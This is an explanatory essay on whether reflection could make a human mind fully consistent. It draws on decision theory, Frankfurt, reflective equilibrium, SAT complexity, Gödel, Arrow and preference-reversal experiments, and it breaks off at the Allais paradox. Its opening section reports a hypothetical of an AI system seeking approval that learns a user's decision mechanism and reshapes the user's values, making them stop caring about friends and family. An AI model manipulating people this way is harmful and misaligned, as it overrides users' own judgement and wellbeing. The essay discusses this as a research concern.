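# Can a fully reflective human mind be both self-consistent and recognisably human?

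## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

People hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and they want things that they cannot rank in one settled order. Careful thought removes some of these conflicts. The dispute is over whether thinking taken as far as it could go would remove them all, and what kind of mind would be left if it did. Much of the dispute belongs to philosophy and to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Artificial intelligence researchers have joined more recently, because anyone who builds a machine to do what a person wants has to decide what that means when the person's wants conflict.

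### The two positions

The first position is that every large mind, meaning one with very many beliefs and preferences, contains contradictions, and that each contradiction gives outsiders a way to steer it. This position combines ideas from different writers. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, model a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns the parts' goals into action. They point out that an AI system trying to win such a person's approval could learn how the mechanism works and then change it. For example, if the user asks for help to be more productive at work, the system might make the user stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. Kulveit and Hadshar do not claim that every contradiction offers an opening like this, or that every large mind must contain contradictions. Those stronger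 claims need separate support.

The second position is that a person could reach consistent preferences which they endorse on reflection. It draws on John Rawls's account of how people bring their principles and judgements into line, and on Harry Frankfurt's work on what it is to have the will one wants. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that Frankfurt began by asking when a desire counts as a person's own, and moved towards an ideal of psychic health in which the person identifies wholeheartedly with some of their wants rather than others. Wholeheartedness does not guarantee consistency, since a person might identify without reservation with circular preferences.

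The two positions could both be partly right, because they are not exact opposites. The first covers contradictions of every sort, including contradictory beliefs, while the second concerns only a person's preferences and their attitude to them. Someone could have settled preferences, approve of them, and still believe incompatible things about the French Revolution. This is a good reason to examine the two positions separately.

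### Four questions

1. Must a large mind contain contradictions? "Must" asks for more than "does". If every person whom psychologists tested turned out to be inconsistent, that would describe people as they are and leave open whether a mind of that size could be otherwise.
2. Do contradictions let others steer it? Steering means deliberately changing what someone believes, wants or does, whether or not they would approve of the method. A good teacher steers, and so does a swindler.
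3. Can the person remove the contradictions by steps that they endorse? A surgeon might one day make somebody's preferences consistent overnight and against their will. That would not give the second position what it needs.
4. Is the result still human?

The second question uses "steering" instead of "manipulation" because it is broad enough to avoid a dispute about the idea of manipulation. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people think about manipulation in a deeply incoherent way, tied to mistaken intuitions about free will.

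The answers constrain one another less than one might expect. Even if a large mind must always contain some contradiction, a person might still be able to remove any particular one they find. If only some contradictions let outsiders exploit a person, someone could be inconsistent for life and lose nothing by it. And if someone did become consistent by steps they approved of throughout, that would not help answer the fourth question.

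### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, comparative evaluations of the form "someone prefers X to Y". A preference therefore differs from the claim that X is better than Y regardless of who is judging, and from a judgment about a single thing, such as "X is good". In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. The mental sense matters here because the dispute is partly about whether people approve of what they prefer.

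People also leave some pairs of options unranked, which makes their preferences incomplete. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She does not find the two equally bad, because if she did, a small extra harm on one side would settle her preference, and it probably would not. Sometimes more knowledge or thought would fill such a gap in exactly one way. In other cases, a person could fill it in several ways and have no reason to choose one over another. In still others, nothing will fill it, because the person has no common standard for comparing the options.

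A utility function gives each option a number, so that the person prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) is greater than u(Y). In the simplest version only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 100, 7, 0. In a more demanding version the differences between the numbers are also meaningful, as they are for temperatures. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure, but in the modern sense the numbers only represent preferences the person already has. Preferences can be represented this way only if they are complete and transitive. Transitivity means that if the person finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then they find X at least as good as Z.

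### Ana's three lives

Ana, an invented person, is comparing a quiet life, an adventurous life and a useful life. She prefers the quiet life to the adventurous one by 3 units, the adventurous life to the useful one by 2, and the useful life to the quiet one by 1. A unit is an amount of money, so she would pay up to 3 units to live quietly rather than adventurously. She has ranked every pair, but her preferences go round in a circle, which is called a preference cycle.

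A person can get into this state without being confused about any single comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Schumm, in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. Ana may be doing something similar. Perhaps she chooses between quiet and adventure based on comfort, between adventure and usefulness based on excitement, and between usefulness and quiet based on conscience.

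No utility function fits her. Suppose there were one. Her first two preferences would require

u(quiet) − u(adventurous) = 3 and u(adventurous) − u(useful) = 2,

and adding these gives u(quiet) − u(useful) = 5. Her third preference requires the same difference to be −1. Put another way, if each life had a fixed number, the differences around the circle would have to add up to 0, and Ana's add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Ignoring the sizes and keeping only the order does not help, because u(quiet) would then have to be greater than itself. (A circle like hers is also the raw material of a money pump, a series of trades, each of which she prefers to make, that leaves her where she began but poorer.)

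### Three kinds of consistency

Belief consistency means that all of a mind's beliefs could be true together. Suppose a man believes that the corner shop shuts at six every weekday, that today is Tuesday, and that he can buy milk there at seven this evening. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, and he may not notice the conflict. Consistent beliefs can still be false. If he were wrong about the day and the closing time in ways that fitted together, he would be consistent but still unable to buy milk.

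Preference consistency means that a mind's preferences contain no cycles and do not reverse when someone describes the same options differently or lists them in another order. Ana's preferences are inconsistent because they contain a cycle. A diner's preferences reverse if he picks the fish over the stew when the menu lists the fish first, but picks the stew when the menu lists the stew first.

Incomplete preferences pass this test, so it requires less than a utility function does. Some stranger cases also pass, such as the encyclopedia's example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain may count every neighbouring pair as equally good and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. This violates transitivity, but it is not a preference cycle like Ana's, because she has a definite preference at every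 step.

Self-endorsement means that a mind, on reflection, approves of its own preferences. Course notes from Pomona College on a 1971 article by Frankfurt describe a smoker who lacks it. The smoker wants to smoke because of a nicotine addiction, but wishes not to have that desire.

The smoker's wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt called it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. A person can have a second-order desire without such a volition. For example, a doctor may want to feel his addicted patients' craving, so as to understand them, without wanting it to move him to take the drug. Frankfurt's best-known illustration compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, but takes it anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also feel conflicting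 desires, but has no view about which of them should move him to act.

Neither addict has self-endorsement. The unwilling one disapproves of what moves him. The wanton neither approves nor disapproves, which shows that a lack of inner protest doesn't prove approval. Second-order desires don't always settle the matter, because they can conflict with each other. A person can want to be ambitious and also want to be free of ambition. The Pomona notes also raise the question of why anyone should stop at second-order desires when there could be third- and fourth-order ones.

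Full self-consistency combines consistent beliefs, consistent preferences and self-endorsement, but a mind can have any one of these without the other two. Ana's circle of preferences does not require her to believe anything contradictory, because accurate reports of all three preferences can be true together. (She would contradict herself if she also believed that she always prefers the better life, since then the quiet life would have to be better than itself.) If she also wishes that adventure had no pull on her, she has only consistent beliefs. A smoker may always rank cigarettes above money and money above exercise, however the question is put, while wishing that he did not and holding inconsistent beliefs about when the shop shuts. Only his preferences are consistent. A traveller whose beliefs about the timetable conflict, and who ranks three holidays in a circle, may think it over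 and find that she likes being a person who never settles. She has only self-endorsement.

### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Someone may hold that one must always keep a promise, but also judge that she was right to miss a promised lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital. She can move towards equilibrium by weakening the principle or taking back the judgement. Harvard University's course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) points out that philosophers also use the phrase for the method of reaching this state and for a theory of what justifies a belief. The dispute about consistent minds mostly concerns the state.

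Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person finds principles that match their existing judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide form, they consider every principle that their judgements might plausibly fit, along with the arguments for each, and may revise anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the pure version "an impossibly demanding method", and Rawls doubted whether anyone could reach the state it aims at. He also left open whether a person's sense of justice would shift radically along the way.

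Most of this literature is about moral judgements, but the procedure also applies to preferences. A person whose preferences about different aspects of a decision conflict can adjust them to fit one another. Ana would weigh her three comparisons against the principle that preferences should not run in a circle, and see which of the four she is most willing to give up. She would have to do that thinking herself, whereas proposals to act on a person's extrapolated volition rely on a prediction of what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

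### Recognisably human, and the same person

The fourth question combines two questions that are easily confused. Being recognisably human means having enough of the traits by which people identify one another as human, and people disagree about which traits those are. Frankfurt (2005) suggests one, the ability to take oneself seriously, which he says only human beings seem to have. They work at finding out what they are really like and whether they can do anything about it. He ties this ability to two features of human nature, rationality and the ability to love. Being the same person, by contrast, means being the continuation of one particular earlier individual.

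A mind could remain human without remaining the same person. Suppose Ana loses all her memories, attachments and tastes in an accident, and her doctors replace them with another woman's. Anyone who met the patient would take her for an ordinary human being, but many people would deny that she was Ana.

Someone could also remain the same person but stop being recognisably human. Suppose Ana lives for a thousand years and changes a little each year, always remembering the years before, until she has no fears, favourites or moments of doubt. John Locke held that consciousness of one's past thoughts and actions is what makes one the same person over time. By that standard she is still Ana, though her old friends might not recognise her as human.

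In his 1971 article, Frankfurt uses "person" in yet another sense, to mean any creature with second-order volitions. According to the Pomona College notes, that definition leaves out young children and some adults, all of whom are human. People who ask whether Ana would still be the same person are asking whether she would still be Ana, not whether she would meet Frankfurt's definition.

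## Whether a large mind must contain contradictions

People have argued on three grounds that a large mind must contain contradictions: it has millions of beliefs and preferences, too many for anyone to check thoroughly; it has beliefs about its own reliability; and its motives conflict. Each is a reason to expect contradictions, but none shows that they are unavoidable.

### Too many beliefs to check

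The most direct way to check beliefs for contradictions is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for a set of propositions. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. For the man who hopes to buy milk, the table needs only four rows, because it covers two propositions, "today is Tuesday" and "I can buy milk at the corner shop at seven". He believes both, but his belief about the closing time implies that he cannot buy milk there at seven if today is Tuesday, so no row makes all his beliefs true.

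Each extra proposition doubles the number of rows in a truth table. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined an ideal computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows. It could just finish a table for 137 independent propositions, but not one for 138, which has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. With the current estimate of the universe's age, about 13.8 billion years, the limit drops to 136.

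A person has far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak made a deliberately crude estimate that an adult's memory holds 2.3 million items, including two million memories of particular events and 100,000 goals. Comparing every pair would take about 2.6 trillion comparisons, or more than 80,000 years at one a second. Comparing pairs would also miss the man's mistake, because any two of his three beliefs could be true together.

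Truth tables are also the easy case. They handle "and", "or" and "not", but many beliefs are about what is true of everything or of something. Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide in every such case whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Cherniak complained that many philosophers had interpreted people as perfectly consistent without asking what this would require of them.

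The calculation shows that a mind cannot guarantee its own consistency by going through every combination, but the mind may still be consistent. Suppose someone knows which of ten million switches are on. Her ten million beliefs cannot conflict, because each is about a different switch. The full truth table would be unimaginably long, but the one row that matches her beliefs is enough to show that they are consistent. The difficulty of checking depends much more on how beliefs are related than on how many there are.

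Even when beliefs do depend on one another, the worst case may not be typical. Computer scientists call the search for a row that makes every statement true the satisfiability problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of checking whether the requirements for a conference timetable are consistent. On the hardest problems, the time taken by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But modern programs avoid writing out the whole table. They try truth values for a few propositions, follow the consequences, and record the cause of any contradiction so as not to repeat it. In the shop example, it takes one step to rule out buying milk at seven, given "today is Tuesday" and the closing time.

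Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that these programs routinely solve problems with millions of variables from hardware design, software analysis and planning. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) puts the figure at tens of millions. This undercuts the idea that a few hundred linked propositions are already too many to check for consistency, although a variable in a circuit is not the same thing as a human memory.

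Nobody can fully explain this success, so it is hard to know whether it would extend to a mind. One suggested explanation is that practical problems fall into clusters with few links between them. Human beliefs may well do the same, since beliefs about cooking rarely bear on beliefs about the French Revolution. However, Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that clustered problems can still be as hard as any satisfiability problem.

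Singh and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which a solver works through a problem in chunks and carries forward a short summary of what it has learned. They prove that if a contradictory set of statements divides into simple chunks with small enough summaries, a short proof of the contradiction exists. They also show that the choice of division matters, since for some problems about arithmetic circuits, one division gives a short proof while another requires exponentially large summaries.

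These programs also fail on some problems that look trivial to people. Anyone who can count can see that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes, but the solvers' style of reasoning needs a proof whose length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Nobody has written out a person's beliefs in a form that would show whether they are easy to check for consistency, like the circuits, or hard, like the pigeon problem. Cherniak's argument therefore makes it likely that a large mind has unnoticed contradictions, but doesn't prove that there are any.

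### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Modesty can also make a person's beliefs inconsistent. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in all his earlier books, so he writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

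The problem gets worse as the book gets longer. Suppose the book contains 1,000 statements, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and the writer should expect ten mistakes. A book of five such statements would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, so its writer would have little reason to apologise for any in the preface.

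A writer can be 99 per cent sure of each statement and almost certain that at least one is false without contradiction. The contradiction appears only when the writer turns high confidence into plain belief. A mind that tracked probabilities and never simply believed anything could avoid this contradiction however large it was, although people do not seem to think like that about most things.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted that this is unwelcome, because the writer would have to change his beliefs to have a rational set, with no way to tell which one to give up. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson allowed that inconsistent beliefs might be rational after all, and questioned the rule that someone who accepts two conclusions separately should accept them together.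 On that view, a consistent mind is possible but may not always be more reasonable than an inconsistent one.

A more technical argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. If it contains enough arithmetic, it can express, in numerical code, the statement that it never derives a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, in his second incompleteness theorem, that such a system cannot derive this statement if it is consistent and a computer could list its axioms.

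Löb's theorem explains this another way. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement P, a system can derive "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. When P is "0 = 1", which is false, the derived statement amounts to saying that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. The system could therefore derive its own consistency only if it could also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

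Being unable to prove one's own consistency is no sign of inconsistency. In standard logic an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency, so a system that cannot prove its own consistency must be consistent. Mathematicians can also prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent using assumptions that go beyond it, although a sceptic can question those assumptions. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, describes borderline exceptions to Gödel's theorem, unusual systems that can prove their own consistency.

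A consistent system can even prove the false statement that it is inconsistent. If we add the axiom "the original system is inconsistent" to a consistent system, the enlarged system is still consistent. Otherwise, the original system could have used the contradiction to prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. *Second-Order Logic*, an essay on the foundations of mathematics, uses a machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic to illustrate the same gap between being consistent and proving it. If arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, its axioms do not rule out the machine finding one.

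Gödel's incompleteness theorems may not apply to people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used them to argue that human thought is not mechanical, because people can recognise the truth of a statement that a given system cannot derive. Critics reply that this requires knowing that the system is consistent, and that people may not know this about themselves. The theorems are also about systems that have fixed axioms and contain everything derivable from them. People forget things, change their minds and fail to draw most of the conclusions open to them, and nobody has a list of their axioms. Even if the theorems did apply, they would limit what a consistent person could prove about herself but would not make her inconsistent.

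### A mind with several motives

The argument from motives concerns preferences. Suppose Ana has three equally strong motives, and each alone would give her a perfectly good ranking of the three lives.

| Motive | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Quiet | Adventurous | Useful |
| Curiosity | Adventurous | Useful | Quiet |
| Duty | Useful | Quiet | Adventurous |

She decides each comparison by a majority of her three motives. The quiet life beats the adventurous one on comfort and duty, the adventurous life beats the useful one on comfort and curiosity, and the useful life beats the quiet one on curiosity and duty. Her overall preferences therefore form the cycle she started with, even though no single motive ranks the lives in a cycle.

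Such cycles need not be common. Three motives can rank three lives in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or one in eighteen, give a cycle. Ten lives contain 120 sets of three, so if the rankings were random, Ana could expect between six and seven of those sets to form cycles. But real motives are not random. If each motive favours some point on the same scale, such as more or less time spent with other people, and ranks lives lower the further they are from that point, an odd number of motives will never produce a majority cycle.

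Ana could instead give each life two points each time it ranks first, one each time it ranks second and none for third. All three lives then get three points, so they tie rather than form a cycle. Suppose she now decides that the quiet life would satisfy her curiosity more than the useful one, though still less than the adventurous one. The quiet life goes up to four points and beats the adventurous life, which still has three. Her choice between those two lives therefore depends on where she ranks the useful one, even though their order has not changed under any of her motives.

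The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this sort of trouble arises with many rules, not just a badly chosen one. Suppose Ana wants a rule that turns any set of her motives' rankings of three or more options into a single complete and transitive ranking. She also wants the overall ranking to put X above Y whenever all her motives do, and to order X and Y based only on how her motives rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the overall ranking follows the same motive whenever that motive favours one option over another.

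Ana could avoid inconsistency, despite the theorem, by letting duty decide everything or by accepting that a third option sometimes affects how she ranks the other two. The theorem also assumes that a motive only ranks the options, without any measure of strength. If Ana can tell that her need for comfort in one comparison is twice as strong as her sense of duty in another, she can add up the strengths. Adding up strengths across different people is harder because they have no obvious common unit.

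Some AI researchers have tried to develop a general theory of minds made up of smaller agents. Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats a mind's goals as agents that try to protect themselves and bargain with one another. One of these goals is to make the others more systematic. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer who most wants his soul to reach heaven and then learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. His goal no longer makes sense as it stands, so he has to drop it or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while he is alive.

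Ngo admits that the theory is speculative. Goals may not understand their situation well enough to bargain, and it is unclear what would make a later self keep an earlier self's agreements. He suggests that someone who breaks their past self's commitments gives their future self little reason to keep the ones they make now. He treats an agent that pursues one simple goal as a special case in which the bargaining between goals has broken down, so he does not claim that every mind is a coalition with unresolved conflicts.

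Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for a mathematical theory that describes wholes and parts in the same terms, so that it can represent conflicts between a company and its departments or a person and their desires. He does not yet have a satisfactory account of when a group of agents counts as one agent. He contrasts a person ruled by an "internal dictatorship", which suppresses many motives, with one whose desires "trust the whole". The dictatorship could make a person's preferences consistent, but he prefers the cooperative arrangement.

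A reader's comment on Kulveit's post shows how the parts can have goals while the whole has none. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. Both may have good reason to flip, for instance if one wins when the results match and the other wins when they differ. But no single goal could make two coin flips the pair's uniquely best choice, because directly choosing the best of the four possible results would do at least as well.

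Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model part of this mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes and define an outcome's value to the agent as the logarithm of its probability, so the agent favours the outcomes it finds more likely. To combine several agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale them so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. One of the original agents gains if its expected value is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

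Suppose Ana's comfort and duty are two such parts, and she gains a new option, teaching in a village school. Comfort gives teaching 70 per cent, a quiet life 29.9 and a useful life 0.1. Duty also gives teaching 70 per cent but swaps the other two figures. With equal weights, the combination gives teaching about 95 per cent and each of the other lives a little over 2. The expected value for each part rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Each part loses some chance of the life it alone favours but gains a much higher chance of teaching, which both like. Averaging the probabilities would leave teaching at 70 per cent, raise the life each part most dislikes to 15 per cent, and lower the expected value for each to −1.47.

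Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one part without harming another. With only two possible outcomes, their multiplying rule has the same limitation for two parts that differ. If one part gives an outcome 90 per cent and the other gives it 70, the combination lies in between, and the first part loses. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain, but some sets of parts are so incompatible that at least one loses whatever the weights. When a part consists of smaller parts, it can also gain while one of them loses. For example, Ana's comfort might gain while her wish for sleep, which is part of it, loses.

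The model is an idealisation suited to neural networks, which are trained to give high probability to the right answer, and applying it to human motives is a large step. However, it separates conflict between an agent's parts from inconsistency in the whole agent, which the argument from motives tends to confuse. When parts of the model are incompatible, some of them lose out, but the combined agent still has exactly one probability, and therefore one value, for each outcome, so it has no preference cycles.

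### Consistency by design

Any mind can avoid preference cycles like Ana's by giving every option a single score and always preferring the higher one. The scores are then a utility function, and no utility function fits a cycle, however many options there are. Comparing 1,000 options in pairs would take 499,500 judgements, plus a check that no set of them formed a circle, while scoring them would take only 1,000 judgements and no such check.

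This is the main objection to the claim that large minds must be inconsistent, and it shows that they need not have preference cycles. But full self-consistency requires more than avoiding cycles. A mind that scores its options can still reverse its preferences when someone describes the same option differently. For example, two contracts can give the same rights in different words, and a mind that scored the wording might prefer one to the other. Working out that the contracts are equivalent can be as hard as the hardest satisfiability problems. A score also helps little if it changes with hunger or mood, because a person could then trade in a circle over the course of a day.

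A mind could similarly keep its beliefs consistent by drawing them all from one complete model of the world. The beliefs would all be true together in the modelled world, even if the real world were different. Keeping the model complete and up to date would be difficult, because the mind would need an opinion on everything and could never provisionally hold two ideas it had not yet reconciled.

Size alone does not force a mind to contradict itself, so the universal claim is false. It may still hold for minds that evolved. Cherniak expected any program for a whole human mind to be a "kludge", an inelegant collection of procedures that work fast enough to be useful and sometimes give wrong answers. Natural selection favoured consistency only as far as it helped people to survive and have children. A little inconsistency may even have helped, for example by letting someone sincerely share a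 belief with their neighbours while acting on a different one at home.

That fallback is too narrow, because a trained neural network, which has not evolved, may also pick up conflicting tendencies from its training data. It is also too strong, because evolution makes contradictions likely but not necessary. A better claim would be that a mind very probably contains contradictions if it acquired its beliefs and motives piecemeal, for different purposes, and had limited time to compare them. Everyone who has ever lived fits that description, though it takes experiments to find out where people's contradictions lie.

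### Keeping contradictions apart

People live with contradictory beliefs, which is surprising because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that a shop is open at seven and that it is not. From "the shop is open at seven" they may infer "the shop is open at seven or the moon is made of cheese". Since they also believe that the shop is not open at seven, they should conclude that the moon is made of cheese, but nobody reasons like this.

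One explanation, closely associated with the philosophers David Lewis and Andy Egan, is that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. Each fragment is consistent, and the person uses different fragments in different situations. The man relies on the belief that he can buy milk at seven when he plans his supper, and on the belief that the shop shuts at six when he tells a visitor about the neighbourhood. He draws sensible conclusions in both situations because he does not use the two beliefs together.

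The structure of human memory makes it plausible that a large mind must contain contradictions. Cherniak (1983) argued that philosophers had almost always idealised memory, and that what we should expect of a rational person depends partly on how memory really works. If someone can keep only about six things in mind at a time, they can remove the contradictions they notice among those six and still have many others involving the rest of their beliefs.

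Fragmentation does not make the man consistent, because his beliefs still cannot all be true. It limits the damage from his contradictions, but it also keeps him from connecting some of his true beliefs. Someone may know that a friend is allergic to nuts and that a certain cake contains almonds, and still serve her the cake because the two facts never came to mind together.

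## How consistent people are when tested

Experimenters who look for contradictions in people have mostly tested preferences, usually with gambles for small sums, because they can observe choices directly, unlike beliefs. A conflict between a person's choices may be noise, which is random variation that could come out differently another day. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) attributes noise to people misperceiving part of the task, not fully understanding it, or slipping when they carry out a choice. The conflict may instead be an error, something the person does regularly but would correct on seeing it. Or it may be a settled conflict, which the person sees, understands and keeps. Settled conflicts count against the view that reflection can make someone's preferences consistent, but noise and error are compatible with it.

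### Cycles and shifting rankings

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic attempt to find cycles in people's preferences. Tversky used five gambles and showed the chance of winning each one as a shaded slice of a wheel. The first offered $5 with a 7 in 24 chance of winning. Each later gamble offered 25 cents less but added 1 in 24 to the chance, so the last offered $4 with an 11 in 24 chance. Neighbouring wheels look almost the same, so a person comparing them may ignore the chances and choose the larger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles is obvious, so the same person may prefer the last to the first, which completes a cycle.

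Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cyclic preferences, and gave them every pair of options 20 times over several weeks. Most of the eight showed the cycle he had predicted. This shows that cycles can be provoked in some people, but we can't tell how common they are from a group selected in this way.

The students did not choose the same way every time, so Tversky had to work from their majority choices, which can mislead. Suppose that each day Ana follows one of her three motives, picked at random, instead of going with the majority of them. Over a year she would choose quiet over adventure, adventure over usefulness, and usefulness over quiet, each on about two-thirds of days. Her majority choices would form a cycle even though her preferences never formed one on any single day.

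Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober allowed for this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). If someone always has some transitive ranking, however often it changes, their choice frequencies must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Ana's frequencies just pass, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Frequencies of 80, 80 and 30 per cent add up to 1.3, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. When the three researchers reanalysed Tversky's data and ran a similar experiment on 18 new people, shifting but transitive rankings could explain most of the apparent cycles.

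The frequencies look the same whether a person's ranking shifted because their attention slipped or because they wanted something different that day, so "noise" is a loose word for this variation. Passing the test also doesn't rule out cycles, since someone who occasionally had a cyclic preference could still satisfy the inequality.

### Choosing and pricing

A more persistent kind of inconsistency appears when people state the same preference in two ways. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic paired bets of nearly equal average value. One bet might offer a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the other a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which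 they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Suppose a person prefers a safer bet to a riskier one, but would sell the safer bet for $4 and the riskier one for $6. If her prices are sincere, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer bet.

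The students in that experiment did not play the bets for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work in Las Vegas and found the same pattern (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, and paid their participants according to their choices, but the reversals persisted. According to the textbook chapter *Laboratory Experiments*, people who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 70 per cent of the time. The opposite reversal occurred only about 13 per cent of the time. Simple random errors should not favour one direction so heavily, so they are a poor explanation. Reversal rates alone cannot distinguish error from settled conflict, because they don't measure what people think of their own reversals.

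Changing how a choice is described can also reverse people's preferences. In a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as letting 400 die, only 22 per cent did. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment can't show which individuals were inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently had they seen the other version.

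### How inconsistent people are

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) describes a rule of consistency as a fairly stark test, because a person either satisfies it or breaks it. Economists therefore also measure how badly people break the rules. Suppose a shopper has 12 coins a week. In the first week, when apples cost 1 coin and pears 2, she buys two apples and five pears. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys five apples and two pears. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 9 coins, with 3 left over. If she prefers more to less, her choices conflict. A common score is the largest fraction of her budget at which the conflict would disappear, here 9/12, or 0.75. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

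Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman used this score in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They had 1,182 Dutch adults divide a budget between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates, knowing that chance would decide which account paid out. The average score was 0.88. People with higher scores tended to be wealthier, even when the researchers compared people of similar income and education, though this correlation does not show that consistency made them wealthier.

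A score of 0.88 suggests that most people are fairly consistent in simple choices, but few are perfectly consistent. The score can't be used to distinguish between the three explanations, because a careless click and a firm conflict can lower it equally. A high score also doesn't show good sense. Someone who always put everything in the first account would score 1, even if the second account sometimes offered twice as much for the same money.

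### Reversals over time

Preferences can also reverse simply because time passes. A standard model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first days of delay and more slowly after that:

V = A/(1 + kD).

A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k measures their impatience. Suppose Ana can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13, and that her k is 1 per day. That makes her far more impatient about money than most people, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

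| Day on which Ana chooses | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 |
| 8 | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 100. Her preference flips on day 8, and on day 10 she takes the 50, although she has learned nothing new about either payment. Someone who discounted by the same proportion for every day of delay would never change preference, because the three days between the payments would always reduce the later payment's relative value by the same amount.

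Ana's ranking is consistent on each day but conflicts between days, and whether the conflict counts as an error depends on which day she is asked. On day 0 she might give the money to a friend to stop herself from taking the 50, and on day 10 she might resent the friend. Experiments often miss this conflict because in many of them participants answer all the questions in one session. If people would take 50 today over 100 in three days, but would wait for the 100 if both payments were ten days further off, their impatience depends on delay. To see whether they change their minds, an experimenter has to ask them again ten days later.

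### What people do when they see the conflict

The evidence closest to the main question comes from experiments that show people their own conflicting choices. The oldest of these concern a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes the puzzle's gambles, which are easier to understand if imagined as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

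| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
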